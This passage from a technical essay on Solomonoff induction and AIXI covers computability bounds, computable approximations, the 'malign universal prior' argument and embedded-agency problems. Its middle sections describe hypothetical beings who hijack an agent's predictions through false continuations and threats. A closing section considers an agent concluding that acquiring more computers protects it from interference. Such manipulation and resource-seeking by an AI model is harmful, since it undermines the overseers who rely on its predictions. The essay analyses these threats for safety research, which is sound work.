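Predictions are harder to approximate than the prior itself. The probability that $x$ continues with a 1 is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and as the estimates of both numbers rise, the ratio can move either way. Suppose the computer has found one 6-bit program that prints $x$ followed by 1, and another that prints $x$ followed by 0. Its estimate is 1/2. If it then finds another 6-bit program that prints 0 after $x$, the estimate falls to 1/3. If it next finds a 5-bit program that prints 1 after $x$, the estimate rises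 to 3/5. The estimates converge to the right value, which makes the prediction limit-computable, but a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one.

### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) places these agents in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how hard they are to compute. Each level contains the problems a computer could solve with an oracle for the level below, a device that answers halting questions about that level. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at worst limit-computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything higher.

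Choosing AIXI's action exactly is harder than estimating its value. Suppose the estimates for two actions are 0.5003 and 0.5001 and keep changing. If the true values are equal, the order of the estimates can keep reversing forever, and an agent that always picks the higher one never settles on an action. The agent can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action's estimate is ahead by more than some margin. It then switches only finitely often and ends with an action close to the best. If the margins shrink fast enough over the agent's life, the total loss stays below any chosen $\varepsilon$.

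The level of incomputability also depends on how value is defined. Hutter's original definition for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in futures that never end, while Leike and Hutter's preferred definition counts every reward the agent receives. With non-negative rewards, the total under the preferred definition can only rise as the calculation extends further ahead. Under the original definition, it can also fall because some futures end, which adds a level of incomputability.

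| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting only endless futures | At most two levels above; not limit-computable on some machines | At most one level above; not limit-computable on some machines |

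Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that exact AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this only for Hutter's original definition on some reference machines. For the newer definition, they prove that optimal agents for certain other environments, which a computer can approximate from below, are not limit-computable. Their bounds for AIXI itself leave the question open. They do prove that AIXI is incomputable on every reference machine. Accepting a near-optimal policy does not always avoid this problem, because on one specially built machine even a policy within 1/9 of the optimum would contain the answers to the halting problem.

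### The diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that rules out any computable universal predictor. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, restates the argument as a conflict between requiring a universal predictor to eventually learn every computable pattern and requiring the predictor itself to be computable.

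Suppose a predictor is computable. A short program can run it, see which bit it considers more likely, and print the other one. For example, take a predictor that gives the next bit a probability of

$$\frac{\text{number of 1s so far} + 1}{\text{number of bits so far} + 2}$$

of being 1. It starts at 1/2, and the hostile program breaks the tie by printing 0. The predictor now gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the program prints 1. That returns the probability to 1/2, and the program prints 0 again. The result is 010101…, a pattern that a child would spot, yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2.

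This also proves that the universal prior is incomputable. If it were computable, the hostile sequence would be too, and by dominance the prior would assign every beginning of that sequence at least some fixed probability, say $2^{-300}$. But each bit of the sequence at least halves the probability the prior assigns, so after 301 bits it would be below $2^{-300}$.

Solomonoff's construction partly avoids the conflict by admitting hypotheses that a computer can only approximate from below. This larger class contains its own mixture, but Sterkenburg shows that a computer cannot approximate the mixture's predictions from below. If it could, a program could print 1s until the rising estimate for another 1 passed one half, then print a 0, and repeat. This would produce a computable sequence that the predictor mispredicts infinitely often, which is impossible for a universal predictor. Using the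 class of all limit-computable predictors does not help, because the original argument then works with a halting oracle, and the same conflict returns at every higher level.

Leike and Hutter apply a similar argument to agents. If AIXI's policy were computable, a computable environment could simulate it, give reward 0 while the agent followed that policy, and give reward 1 forever after the first departure. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own policy, while departing would be worth at least this environment's prior weight. AIXI would therefore depart from its own policy, a contradiction. The same construction gives every deterministic computable agent a computable environment where it never receives any reward, although a single different action would have brought the maximum reward from then on.

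### Why this is a safety problem

An agent that has to act must stop calculating at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and so cannot be universal. If no program can decide this, the ideal is unattainable in practice.

An approximation of AIXI can lack guarantees in exactly the worlds that matter for safety. Suppose an agent ignores every program that takes more than a million steps to reproduce the agent's history. A world whose program is short but exceeds this limit gets zero weight, and no evidence can raise that weight while the limit stays the same. If only such worlds predict a certain trap, the agent gives the trap zero probability. AIXI would give those worlds substantial weight because their programs are short, so a proof that relies on that weight does not cover the approximation.

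Raymond Solomonoff defended his predictor as a "gold standard" for practical systems. This defense has some merit, since a method with limits on time and program length approaches the ideal as the limits grow, but that does not establish how well the method works at any particular limit. Sterkenburg also shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and finite limits.

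A proof that AIXI fails also does not show that a computable variant fails. However, the failure caused by the dogmatic prior does carry over to any Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include the threatened punishment.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of universal priors cannot rely on both of their standard replies to the two most common objections. They answer the objection that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary by saying that different universal priors converge as data comes in, and the objection that the prior is incomputable by saying that a computer can approximate it.

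The convergence reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If two probability distributions agree on which events have probability zero, then each gives probability 1 to their predictions becoming arbitrarily close. Universal priors meet this condition, because each dominates the other. (Even so, they can disagree forever on some exceptional sequences.)

Computable approximations need not come to agree as they see more shared evidence. By the diagonal argument, each gives probability zero to its own hostile sequence, but another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Neth's example uses a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin flip. Its hostile sequence, with ties broken towards 0, is all zeros. A second predictor could start by giving equal probability to fair coin flips and to endless zeros. After ten zeros, its odds are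 1,024 to 1 for endless zeros, and they double with each further zero. The first predictor still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and gives endless zeros probability zero, so the two predictors' forecasts move further apart as the zeros continue.

One objection is that a system could hold the true universal prior and use the approximation only to report its beliefs. Neth replies that a physical system can plausibly only represent and act on a computable prior. Another response is to accept only approximations that assign zero probability to the same events. That would restore convergence, but every accepted approximation would have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance of any data, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

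Neth shows that permanent disagreement is possible, not that it is common. Two mixtures over the same list of hypotheses still converge if the list contains the true one, however different their weights. However, changing the reference machine adds only a fixed number of errors for an ideal predictor, and Neth's argument shows that this general reassurance does not extend to computable predictors. For them, the choice of machine or approximation method can matter forever.

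### AIXItl

Hutter designed AIXItl as a computable version of AIXI with limits on time, $t$, and program length, $l$. As his 2003 paper describes it, AIXItl chooses among programs of at most $l$ bits, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its own value. Then, each time it must act, it runs every program with such a proof for up to $t$ computation steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

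AIXItl keeps a form of optimality, since no candidate within the limits can justify a higher estimate. However, it excludes any good policy whose value has no short enough proof. It is also far too slow to use, because each action takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps in addition to the proof search. For $l = 100$ and a billion steps per candidate, a machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe to choose one action.

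### Context trees and trained networks

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), Veness and colleagues built an agent that ran on ordinary computers. It replaces the class of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. An algorithm called context-tree weighting averages over all 458,330 trees of depth at most five by updating only six nodes for each new bit. The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of adding up every one. From experience, the agent learned small games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a version of Pacman in which it saw only part of the maze.

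The agent's predictor still dominates every tree in its class, so it predicts well if one of them is right, but it cannot learn patterns that need a longer memory than the trees have. Suppose a warning signal appears after every 100 zeros, and the trees see only the last 20 bits. The situation "20 zeros in a row" then occurs 81 times per cycle, and the signal follows once. The predictor eventually gives the signal a probability of 1/81 each time and never learns when it is due, although a very short program could predict it perfectly.

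In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) tried to build the universal prior into neural networks through training. They ran random programs on a universal machine, with limits on running time and memory, and trained networks to predict the outputs. In theory, a network that perfectly minimised the expected prediction error would match the mixture over those programs, and would approach Solomonoff's predictor as the limits grew. In the experiments, larger networks predicted better. But the method gives no guarantee for any particular trained network, because no theorem bounds how far its error is from the minimum. The networks also only predict, so a designer would have to add a way of choosing actions.

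### AIQI

AIXI models its environment and plans within the model. Much of practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning the system learns directly how much reward follows from an action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. Its hypotheses are return-predictors, which assign probabilities to the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps.

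This total becomes known only after $H$ steps. AIQI therefore inserts it into the history only at every $N$-th step, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, so each inserted total is complete before the next prediction. It uses $N$ predictors with staggered starting points, so one is available at every step. With probability $1-\tau$, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted total, and otherwise it picks an action at random.

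Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1 in every environment covered by their assumptions. For a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one sufficient choice is $\tau = 0.001$, $H = 66$, $N = 104$, and totals rounded to 1,000 levels. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can stop exploring too early.

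This requires AIQI to explore forever. If there are two actions, it takes the one it considers worse with probability 1/2,000. If two such mistakes in a row are fatal, the agent has a one in 4 million chance of destroying itself each time it faces that pair of choices. If it keeps facing them, it will eventually destroy itself, even though the theorem still holds.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn from another agent's record. Suppose a left door gives a reward of 0.5, and a right door leads to a switch that gives a reward of 1. The recorded agent often chose the right door but seldom pressed the switch. AIXI can combine these facts and plan to go right and press the switch. AIQI learns that going right usually led to little reward, so it goes left. Kim and Lee prove that this kind of failure can persist however long the record grows. Wyeth's suggestion to correct an agent's prior with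 a well-chosen history therefore needs a separate proof for each type of agent.

AIQI's hypotheses must include a correct description of its own future rewards, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult it. The general agent therefore still cannot be run as an ordinary program, even though it has no world model.

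Kim and Lee also repair a proof for Self-AIXI, a close relative of AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead of planning. They report that the original proof made unjustified assumptions, and they prove that a version of the agent that sometimes acts at random is near-optimal.

### Which proofs survive

Many results about universal agents require only a countable class of hypotheses, each with a positive weight, that contains the true environment, rather than the full universal prior. For any such class, dominance holds, total prediction error is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, and the agent learns the value of its own policy. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 proof about a pessimistic agent that can hand control to a mentor also assumes a countable class containing the true environment.

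Such a class can be small enough for a computer to handle. If an agent gives equal weight to 1,000 simulators and one of them is correct, its total expected prediction error is at most $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats. The mixture of the simulators is a computable environment, so by Leike and Hutter's result, a computer with enough time can calculate a near-optimal policy for it.

Other proofs depend on the class containing all computable worlds, whatever weights the prior gives them. The proof that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything uses a second world that matches the real one until the agent makes some later attempt. A class of 1,000 simulators may contain no such world, so an agent using that class could become asymptotically optimal for it without trying every dangerous plan.

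Only a few results depend on the weights themselves. The error limit of $K(\mu)\ln 2$ requires weights of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and the claim that beings inside short programs could influence an agent's predictions depends on how much weight those programs receive.

If the class does not contain the true environment, most of these guarantees fail, but one for prediction remains. Sterkenburg proves that on every sequence, a mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most the logarithm of 1 over that hypothesis's weight. For 1,000 equally weighted simulators, the excess over the best one is at most about 10 bits. This bound does not apply to actions the agent has not taken, and the best simulator may still be wrong about a rare danger. To use the stronger theorems, a designer has to show that the class contains the true environment. The designer cannot do this with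 a computable predictor that covers every computable environment, because the diagonal argument shows that no such predictor exists.

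## Whether the universal prior can be manipulated from within

Some programs in a universal prior describe whole universes, some of which may contain intelligent beings. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could deliberately control some of the prior's predictions. People who accept this argument call the prior malign. The argument is informal, and whether it succeeds depends on rough estimates of how long certain programs are.

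### The argument in steps

Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, works out the details of Christiano's proposal. The argument has six steps:

1. A universal prior weighs programs by their length and ignores their running time. A short program can therefore simulate a universe for trillions of years without losing any weight.
2. Some simulated universes produce intelligent beings with goals, and over time these beings gain control of much of their surroundings.
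3. The program also needs a reading rule, which turns events in its universe into a string of symbols. It might read one location at regular intervals. The inhabitants may discover that their physics is simple enough to matter in a universal prior, and work out which locations a simple rule would read.
4. They look for other worlds where someone uses a universal prior to make important decisions. They then write the data that this person has seen into the locations they have chosen.
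5. While they copy the data correctly, the program that contains them gains weight relative to programs that predict the data less well.
6. When a decision matters to them, they write a false continuation, and the person acts on it.

Xu illustrates the third step with a program that simulates our universe. Every hour from the year 2100, it prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control the output by moving iron. The rule is too complicated to have much weight in the prior, so anyone trying to influence a universal prior would look for a simpler one. A tempting target would be a person using the prior to decide which program to write and run next, because a false prediction could lead that person to run one that serves the manipulators.

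Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly for a while and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, unless the lie is written into the program. Here the program contains the physics, a starting state and a reading rule, and the inhabitants come up with the plan to lie themselves.

### Counting the bits

Suppose a predictor receives data from a camera. The honest hypothesis simulates our universe and reads off the camera's data. It needs $P$ bits for the physics and starting state, and $L$ bits to locate the data. The manipulating hypothesis needs $P'$ bits for its own universe and $C$ bits for a reading rule that its inhabitants control. It also needs $D$ bits because only some civilisations attempt the manipulation, and $T$ bits because they must choose which data to copy.

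The last two costs come from probabilities. If the inhabitants attempt the manipulation with a probability of 1 per cent, only a hundredth of the program's weight supports it, which is equivalent to about 7 extra bits. If both hypotheses have predicted all the data so far, the odds in favour of manipulation are

$$2^{(P+L)-(P'+C+D+T)}$$

The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the comparison.

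| Cost | Honest hypothesis | Manipulating hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Physics and starting state | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Reading rule | 300 bits | 80 bits |
| Share of civilisations that try | none | 10 bits |
| Choice of data to copy | none | 150 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 640 bits |

With these numbers, the odds are $2^{60}$ to 1 in favour of manipulation. If specifying the choice of data took 250 bits instead of 150, the odds would be $2^{40}$ to 1 against it.

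The physics may take about as many bits to specify in both hypotheses, since the honest one also needs a universe that produces life. The comparison is then between $L$ and $C+D+T$. An honest program has to single out one camera among all the places in its universe that a rule could read, while the manipulators can skip stars and dust clouds and copy only data that someone is using to make an important decision. Christiano made this point in the discussion of *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, an online essay that disputes his argument. He put $T$ at the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictions the manipulators want to influence, regardless of how hard it is to locate the camera directly.

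Xu gives rough figures for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. He cites a 6-byte program as the shortest known for it, and guesses that 8 more bytes could describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 more a reading rule. The total is 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. He guesses that describing a situation in which someone is using a particular universal prior for an important decision takes about a million bytes. These figures suggest that the physics is a small part of the total description length. They do not show which hypothesis is shorter, because both have to account for the same million bytes of data.

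Xu also estimates how much the manipulators gain by being selective. They might target only one in a million to one in a billion universes, choosing those whose reference machine gives the manipulators' own universe a short description. If only one decision in a thousand is important, the combined gain is a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, or about 30 to 40 bits. This gain, known as the anthropic update, could decide a close comparison, but it would make little difference if the manipulators needed hundreds of extra bits for the reading rule.

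The *Response* proposes a third hypothesis that could outweigh both. A program could select important data directly, without simulating a civilisation to do it. This would give the same saving without involving a civilisation that has a reason to lie. In the discussion, the essay's author guessed that this program would take 30 bits. For the manipulators, he or she guessed 18 bits for life to emerge, 18 for the output not to have started yet, 40 for finding a reading rule they control, 15 for deciding to copy important data and 5 for deciding to lie. These add up to 96 bits, so on these guesses the direct program has $2^{66}$ times the weight.

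Christiano answered that a program could also search many worlds for signals that their inhabitants had deliberately made easy to find. He thought it extremely likely that such signals are easier to specify than "important predictions". The essay's author agreed that this search would save the manipulators many bits, and tentatively put the two search rules within 8 to 15 bits of each other. But the author had estimated 18 to 150 bits for finding a reading rule, a range too wide to resolve a difference of 15 bits.

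### What changes for an agent that acts

A predictor has some protection against manipulation because a program loses weight each time it makes a false prediction. In a review published with Xu's essay, John Wentworth points out that, given enough data, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff's. Manipulators therefore cannot mislead the predictor forever. If the honest program has 700 bits, as in the table, a predictor that always guesses the more likely bit makes at most 700 errors.

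However, this limit applies to the number of errors, not the damage each one does. Manipulators could save their lies for the 700 most important predictions. According to a reply to Wentworth, they could also wait for decisions where the predictor never finds out whether it was right.

An agent such as AIXI has less protection because its actions determine which predictions it tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step from its normal work. It could instead run a program that the manipulators want it to run, which would leave it with 0.3 per step. The manipulating hypotheses have 90 per cent of the weight. They correctly predict the 0.3 but falsely predict that refusing will bring a reward of 0 forever. The agent calculates the value of refusing as

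$$0.9\cdot 0 + 0.1\cdot 0.5 = 0.05$$

This is less than 0.3, so the agent runs the program and never discovers that the threat was false. Any weight above 40 per cent on the manipulating hypotheses would have been enough.

A dogmatic prior creates the same trap, but it requires a specially built reference machine. If Christiano is right, a similar threat could arise on an ordinary machine. A trusted mentor could expose the threat by refusing on the agent's behalf, unless the manipulators had predicted punishment only for the agent's own refusals.

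### Whether the manipulators could know what to write

The *Response* argues that the inhabitants of a program cannot see its output, because nothing the program prints affects their universe. They also don't know which events the program reads or whether it has already started printing. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, another of the same length prints a 0 in that situation. It concludes that the inhabitants have almost no deliberate control over the prior.

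Christiano replies that the manipulators don't need to know which program contains them, as long as their actions make some of the possible programs print the right string. They could try many channels at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter into patterns, creating particle collisions of unprecedented energy or building a quadrillion cameras. Uncertainty about how the output works also reduces the weight of the honest hypothesis, since the people who built the real camera knew nothing about reading rules either. The manipulators need a rule that starts late, after a long delay or a particular signal, but so does an honest program that reads a camera built billions of years after its universe began.

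This answers the claim that the inhabitants' ignorance puts them at a special disadvantage, but it does not show that the reading rules they can control are simpler than one that locates the camera. Christiano thinks they are far simpler, because nobody designed the camera to be easy for a simple program to read.

The manipulators would also have to work out what the data in the other world looks like. The prior does not penalise them for computation, but their resources are limited and they may prefer to use them for something else. Xu replies that the manipulators could do much of this work once and reuse it for many targets. Some universes may also have so much computing power that simulating simpler ones would take little of it. He concedes that the manipulators would need more resources if the decision depended on precise details of our history.

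The blogger nostalgebraist raises a more basic problem in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024). Since the universal prior is incomputable, nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate someone who does, so the manipulators can study only computable substitutes. Although they can influence the true prior, they can't work out which influence would serve their goals. They can work this out for a substitute but may have no influence over it.

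One reason is that simulation takes time. The manipulators could influence a substitute only if it ran their universe as one of its programs. Their simulation of the person using the substitute would therefore contain a copy of their own universe, which would run more slowly than the original because the simulation also has to compute everything around it. By the time the copy reached the point at which the person reads their message, the manipulators themselves would be long past that point and unable to change what they wrote.

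The other reason is that people with limited time prefer methods that give quick answers. Such methods would give little weight to a program that has to simulate billions of years of cosmic history before it prints anything useful.

A reply under nostalgebraist's essay compares the manipulators to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. Similarly, the manipulators might reason about the other world without simulating it in full. In response, nostalgebraist doubts that such approximations stay accurate. The manipulators' approximation of the prior contains a model of beings like themselves, who use an even rougher approximation. The errors may grow with each layer.

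Other commenters suggested using a reflective oracle to avoid the problem. Its answers would have to remain correct after the manipulators had reacted to them. One commenter suspected that the only stable message would then be random noise. Another replied that if only two of $2^{100}$ possible messages were stable, the oracle would still provide 99 bits of information about which message the manipulators would send. Neither gave a formal model.

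The expert example shows that someone can influence a choice without being able to reproduce the whole process behind it. Christiano's argument also requires that beings in a computable world can do this with an incomputable prior. Neither the example nor his description of manipulators searching other universes for people who use the prior shows that they can.

### Competing manipulators and the choice of machine

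If many civilisations try to influence the same decision in different directions, their efforts might cancel out, and each might then conclude that trying wastes resources. Xu replies that the prior's weight on a program falls so quickly with the program's length that one simple universe may dominate. Civilisations with different goals may also care about different decisions.

Even 100 equally strong rivals could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, which would give each a hundredth of the influence on average. Christiano expects they would bargain with one another early in their history to avoid wasting resources.

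Manipulators with a large lead would lose little of their share of the total weight by acting with a low probability. In the discussion of the *Response*, Christiano gives the example of manipulators with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypothesis, or 99.9 per cent of the total. If they acted only half the time, they would still have 99.8 per cent. Competition between manipulators would not help the honest hypothesis either, because their combined weight would still determine the predictions even if their influences on a particular decision cancelled out.

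The reference machine determines whose universe has a short description. Xu suggests choosing the machine using precise historical data that outsiders would need a lot of computing power to simulate. Manipulators could not then tell which predictors favoured their universe, so they would lose the part of their saving that comes from targeting those predictors. The proposal assumes that no civilisation has enough computing power to simulate the history, and that civilisations favoured by different machines do not cooperate. An unpredictably chosen machine could also be a bad one, so the designer would still have to check that it gives reasonable weights to ordinary hypotheses.

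### Penalising running time

Another remedy is to change the prior so that slow programs lose weight. The speed prior adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. In simplified form, a program $p$ that runs for $t(p)$ steps has the weight

$$2^{-(\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p))} = \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p)}$$

Suppose a program needs $10^{60}$ steps to simulate a universe until its inhabitants start making predictions. It pays a penalty of about 199 bits. A fast predictor that needs $10^{12}$ steps pays about 40. The manipulating program would have to be at least 159 bits shorter to have the same weight. (Both running times are invented.)

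The penalty applies equally to an honest program that simulates our whole universe. The speed prior therefore favours programs that predict the data with approximations and shortcuts. Xu thinks this might greatly reduce the influence of simulated civilisations, although a universe whose inhabitants develop very quickly could still have a large weight.

Xu also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can be malign too. A fast program may contain a slower one, for instance if it searches for a neural network and then uses the one it finds. Finding a fast network could take longer than finding a slow one, so the fastest program overall may contain a slow network, which could use the extra time to pursue its own goals.

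The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy argues in another review published with Xu's essay that the threat doesn't depend on running a simulation. A capable reasoner could work out in general terms which civilisations are common in simple universes and what they would want, and might then conclude that one of them is probably simulating it. Kosoy therefore expects the same problem with speed priors and neural networks if the system favours simple explanations, its hypotheses directly predict its own observations, and it can reason well enough to find the argument. On this view, a speed penalty blocks the version of the threat in which a program simulates a universe step by step, but not the version that relies on abstract reasoning.

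### The argument from simulation

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi argues that the details of Solomonoff induction add little to the case that the prior is malign. He holds that a more general argument from simulation, which doesn't involve program lengths, can replace them. Suppose a decision-maker believes that 1,000 simulations each contain someone with exactly its observations, and that only one such person exists outside a simulation. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of them, it has a 1,000/1,001 probability of being in a simulation. If it also believes that the simulators interfere after important decisions, it should take their wishes into account.

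This version would apply to anyone who counts copies in this way, including people. It also suggests a defence of the universal prior. If the evidence really does indicate that an agent is in a simulation, it is not a flaw in the prior that the agent comes to believe this.

Cole Wyeth used to defend the prior on these grounds, but *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why he partly changed his view. He uses the name Predictoria for the world where someone uses the prior and Adversaria for the manipulators' world. He quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who assumes that both worlds have the same laws of physics but different starting states. Describing either the real Predictoria or a simulated one then requires these laws, a starting state and a pointer to the right place, and Dai argues that the two descriptions have roughly the same length. If Adversaria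 runs a trillion simulations, together they have about a trillion times the weight of the real Predictoria, an advantage of 40 bits. This assumes that civilisations like Adversaria are not much rarer than those like Predictoria.

Wyeth had thought that Adversaria gained no advantage, because its simulators would also have to specify which planet to simulate. He changed his mind when Sam Eisenstat and others pointed out that the universal prior has no built-in assumption that its data comes from a predictor rather than, for example, from inside a star. The honest hypothesis therefore has to use bits to specify that the data comes from the sensors of a robot or the inputs of a brain. The Adversaria hypothesis can leave out much of this information, because the simulators care only about decision-makers. People who use the prior already know that whatever is making the predictions is part of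 the universe, so Wyeth regards the omission of this fact from the prior as a mistake that manipulators might exploit.

Wyeth still has doubts about the argument. It requires Adversaria to have simple physics, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Adversaria's inhabitants must also care very much about influencing other possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical error. Each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against the manipulating hypothesis, although he thinks the fear of interference could affect Predictoria for many years. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

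A commenter under Wyeth's essay suggested that an agent could remove the manipulators' motive by refusing to give in to them. AIXI cannot adopt such a policy to deter them, because it treats their threats like any other prediction about reward.

### The most important premise

The argument depends most on the premise that manipulators can specify the agent's data in fewer bits than an honest hypothesis can. It is easier to accept that some short programs contain intelligent life, because there are so many programs and only one suitable universe has to exist. The manipulators' motives matter less, since if only one civilisation in a billion tried to influence the prior, this would add only about 30 bits to their specification of the data. A proof that no civilisation could work out what to write would defeat this version of the argument, but nostalgebraist's objections do not amount to such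 a proof.

The number of bits needed to locate the data could differ by hundreds between the manipulators' hypothesis and the honest one, and a lead of only 30 bits would give the manipulators more than 99.9999999 per cent of the weight. An agent that acted only when all its reasonably likely hypotheses agreed would then ignore the honest one. Christiano, Wyeth and the *Response* all estimate the number of bits by intuition.

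A designer could reduce the manipulators' advantage by building in the assumption that the data belongs to a predictor facing important decisions. Christiano says his original claim concerned only the unmodified prior. Kosoy would go further and remove the need for hypotheses to locate the agent's data. She expects malign hypotheses would still exist but would lose their enormous advantage in length. That advantage arises because a universal agent's hypotheses describe a stream of percepts without specifying that anything in the world is predicting it.

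## An agent that is modelled as outside its world

AIXI's formula contains the dualistic assumption that nothing in the environment can change how the agent chooses its actions. In every future the agent considers, even one where its computer has been destroyed, it still chooses the best available action. The assumption is false for a robot, because heat, magnets, power cuts and engineers can change what the robot's computer calculates.

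### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that can drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. AIXI has no hypothesis in which this would stop it from choosing actions. It can represent the event only as a change in its percepts or as a loss of influence over them.

Some of these representations would normally lead an agent that strongly believed them to leave the anvil alone. A program that simulates the room and reads the signal in the camera's cable would predict a dead cable. Another might print no further percepts, which AIXI values the same as a reward of 0 forever. A third might ignore every later action. The difficulty is how much weight these programs have before an anvil has ever hit the computer.

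In the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues that AIXI has very little reason to expect its experience to end. The simplest program that fits its past percepts needs no special rule for such an ending, since none has occurred, and every earlier run of zero rewards was temporary. An agent that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory, and one that knows about its camera might expect a clearer view once the lens is removed. AIXI cannot learn that it could die by watching others die, as a person can, because it cannot count itself as one of the minds it observes. Bensinger would replace AIXI's fixed link between percepts and program outputs with uncertain hypotheses about how physical states give rise to experience.

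His argument about simplicity is inconclusive. A program that simulates physics and reads a cable needs no extra rule to predict that the cable goes dead, since the physics already implies it. Nobody has proved which kind of program would have more weight after a realistic history.

Damage that leaves the robot's senses intact is a harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot has 100 steps left. Two levers are beyond a strong magnet, and at each step a lamp shows which lever gives a reward of 1. The short path takes no time but passes the magnet, which scrambles the robot's processor so that it pulls levers at random from then on. A detour avoids the magnet but takes 20 steps. An agent that expects to keep choosing well values the short path at 100 and the detour at 80, so it takes the short path and earns only about 50 by pulling levers at random.

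### Can experience teach the agent to avoid damage?

Hutter defends AIXI by arguing that people believed in an immaterial soul for much of history and still mostly avoided injuring themselves. Pain helped them, and designers could similarly lower an agent's reward whenever it risked damage. The agent could learn to avoid this signal without understanding it.

Bensinger raises three objections to training by punishment. The agent learns to fear only what its programmers recognise as dangerous, and they may miss some dangers. Small punishments near the edge of a cliff do not rule out a large reward at the bottom, so the agent may jump to find out. It may also notice that it is punished only when someone's hand is near the button, and jump when nobody is there. A huge punishment might prevent such tests, but fear of it could then dominate everything the agent does.

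Cole Wyeth's stronger reply is that engineers could first tamper with the agent's hardware in harmless ways, so that it learns how interference works and infers what an anvil would do. This requires a small change to AIXI, because the ordinary version learns nothing from tampering that alters its choices.

Suppose engineers hold a weak magnet near the robot 100 times, and it pulls the wrong lever in about half the trials. In a bad trial, the history records that the lamp indicated the right-hand lever, the agent pulled the left-hand one and the reward was 0. The hypothesis that magnets are harmless also predicts a reward of 0 for that pull, and it loses no weight for failing to predict the pull itself, because actions are inputs. AIXI treats the mistake as if someone else had briefly taken over the controls, and it still values the short path at 100. If the magnet had disturbed the cable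 to the robot's arm instead, the history would have recorded a correct choice followed by a wrong movement, and AIXI could have learned from it.

Wyeth's variant ignores the recorded actions and uses the percepts to recalculate what AIXI would have done at each past step. In the example, it finds that AIXI would have pulled the right lever, while the camera shows the arm moving left. Such mismatches happen only near the magnet, so hypotheses in which magnets disrupt the robot's movements gain weight. The agent now values the short path at 50 and takes the detour. Wyeth proves that the variant does as well under interference as ordinary AIXI would in a world that altered its moves in the same way, provided a program can describe the interference.

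The reply works only if engineers know how to tamper safely, and the agent learns only about dangers that resemble the tampering closely enough for simple physics to connect them. The proof also assumes that the agent recalculates AIXI's choices exactly, but a real machine could only approximate them. A machine that later gained computing power would disagree with some of its earlier choices and might mistake them for interference. It could then conclude that acquiring more computers protects it from interference. Wyeth considers this possible for some approximations but has not been able to prove it.

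### When the memory is part of the world

Wyeth's repair relies on an accurate memory of past percepts. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study what happens when the environment can rewrite that memory. An agent can detect some of these changes by recalculating its past choices. If its memory contains an action it would never have taken after the recorded percepts, the memory is false.

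An environment can alter the agent's memory without creating such contradictions if it does so carefully. Suppose it lets the agent act for 100 steps, erases the last 50 from memory, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats this forever. The memory always looks consistent to the agent. After 10,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory 100 times and the agent remembers only about 5,000 steps.

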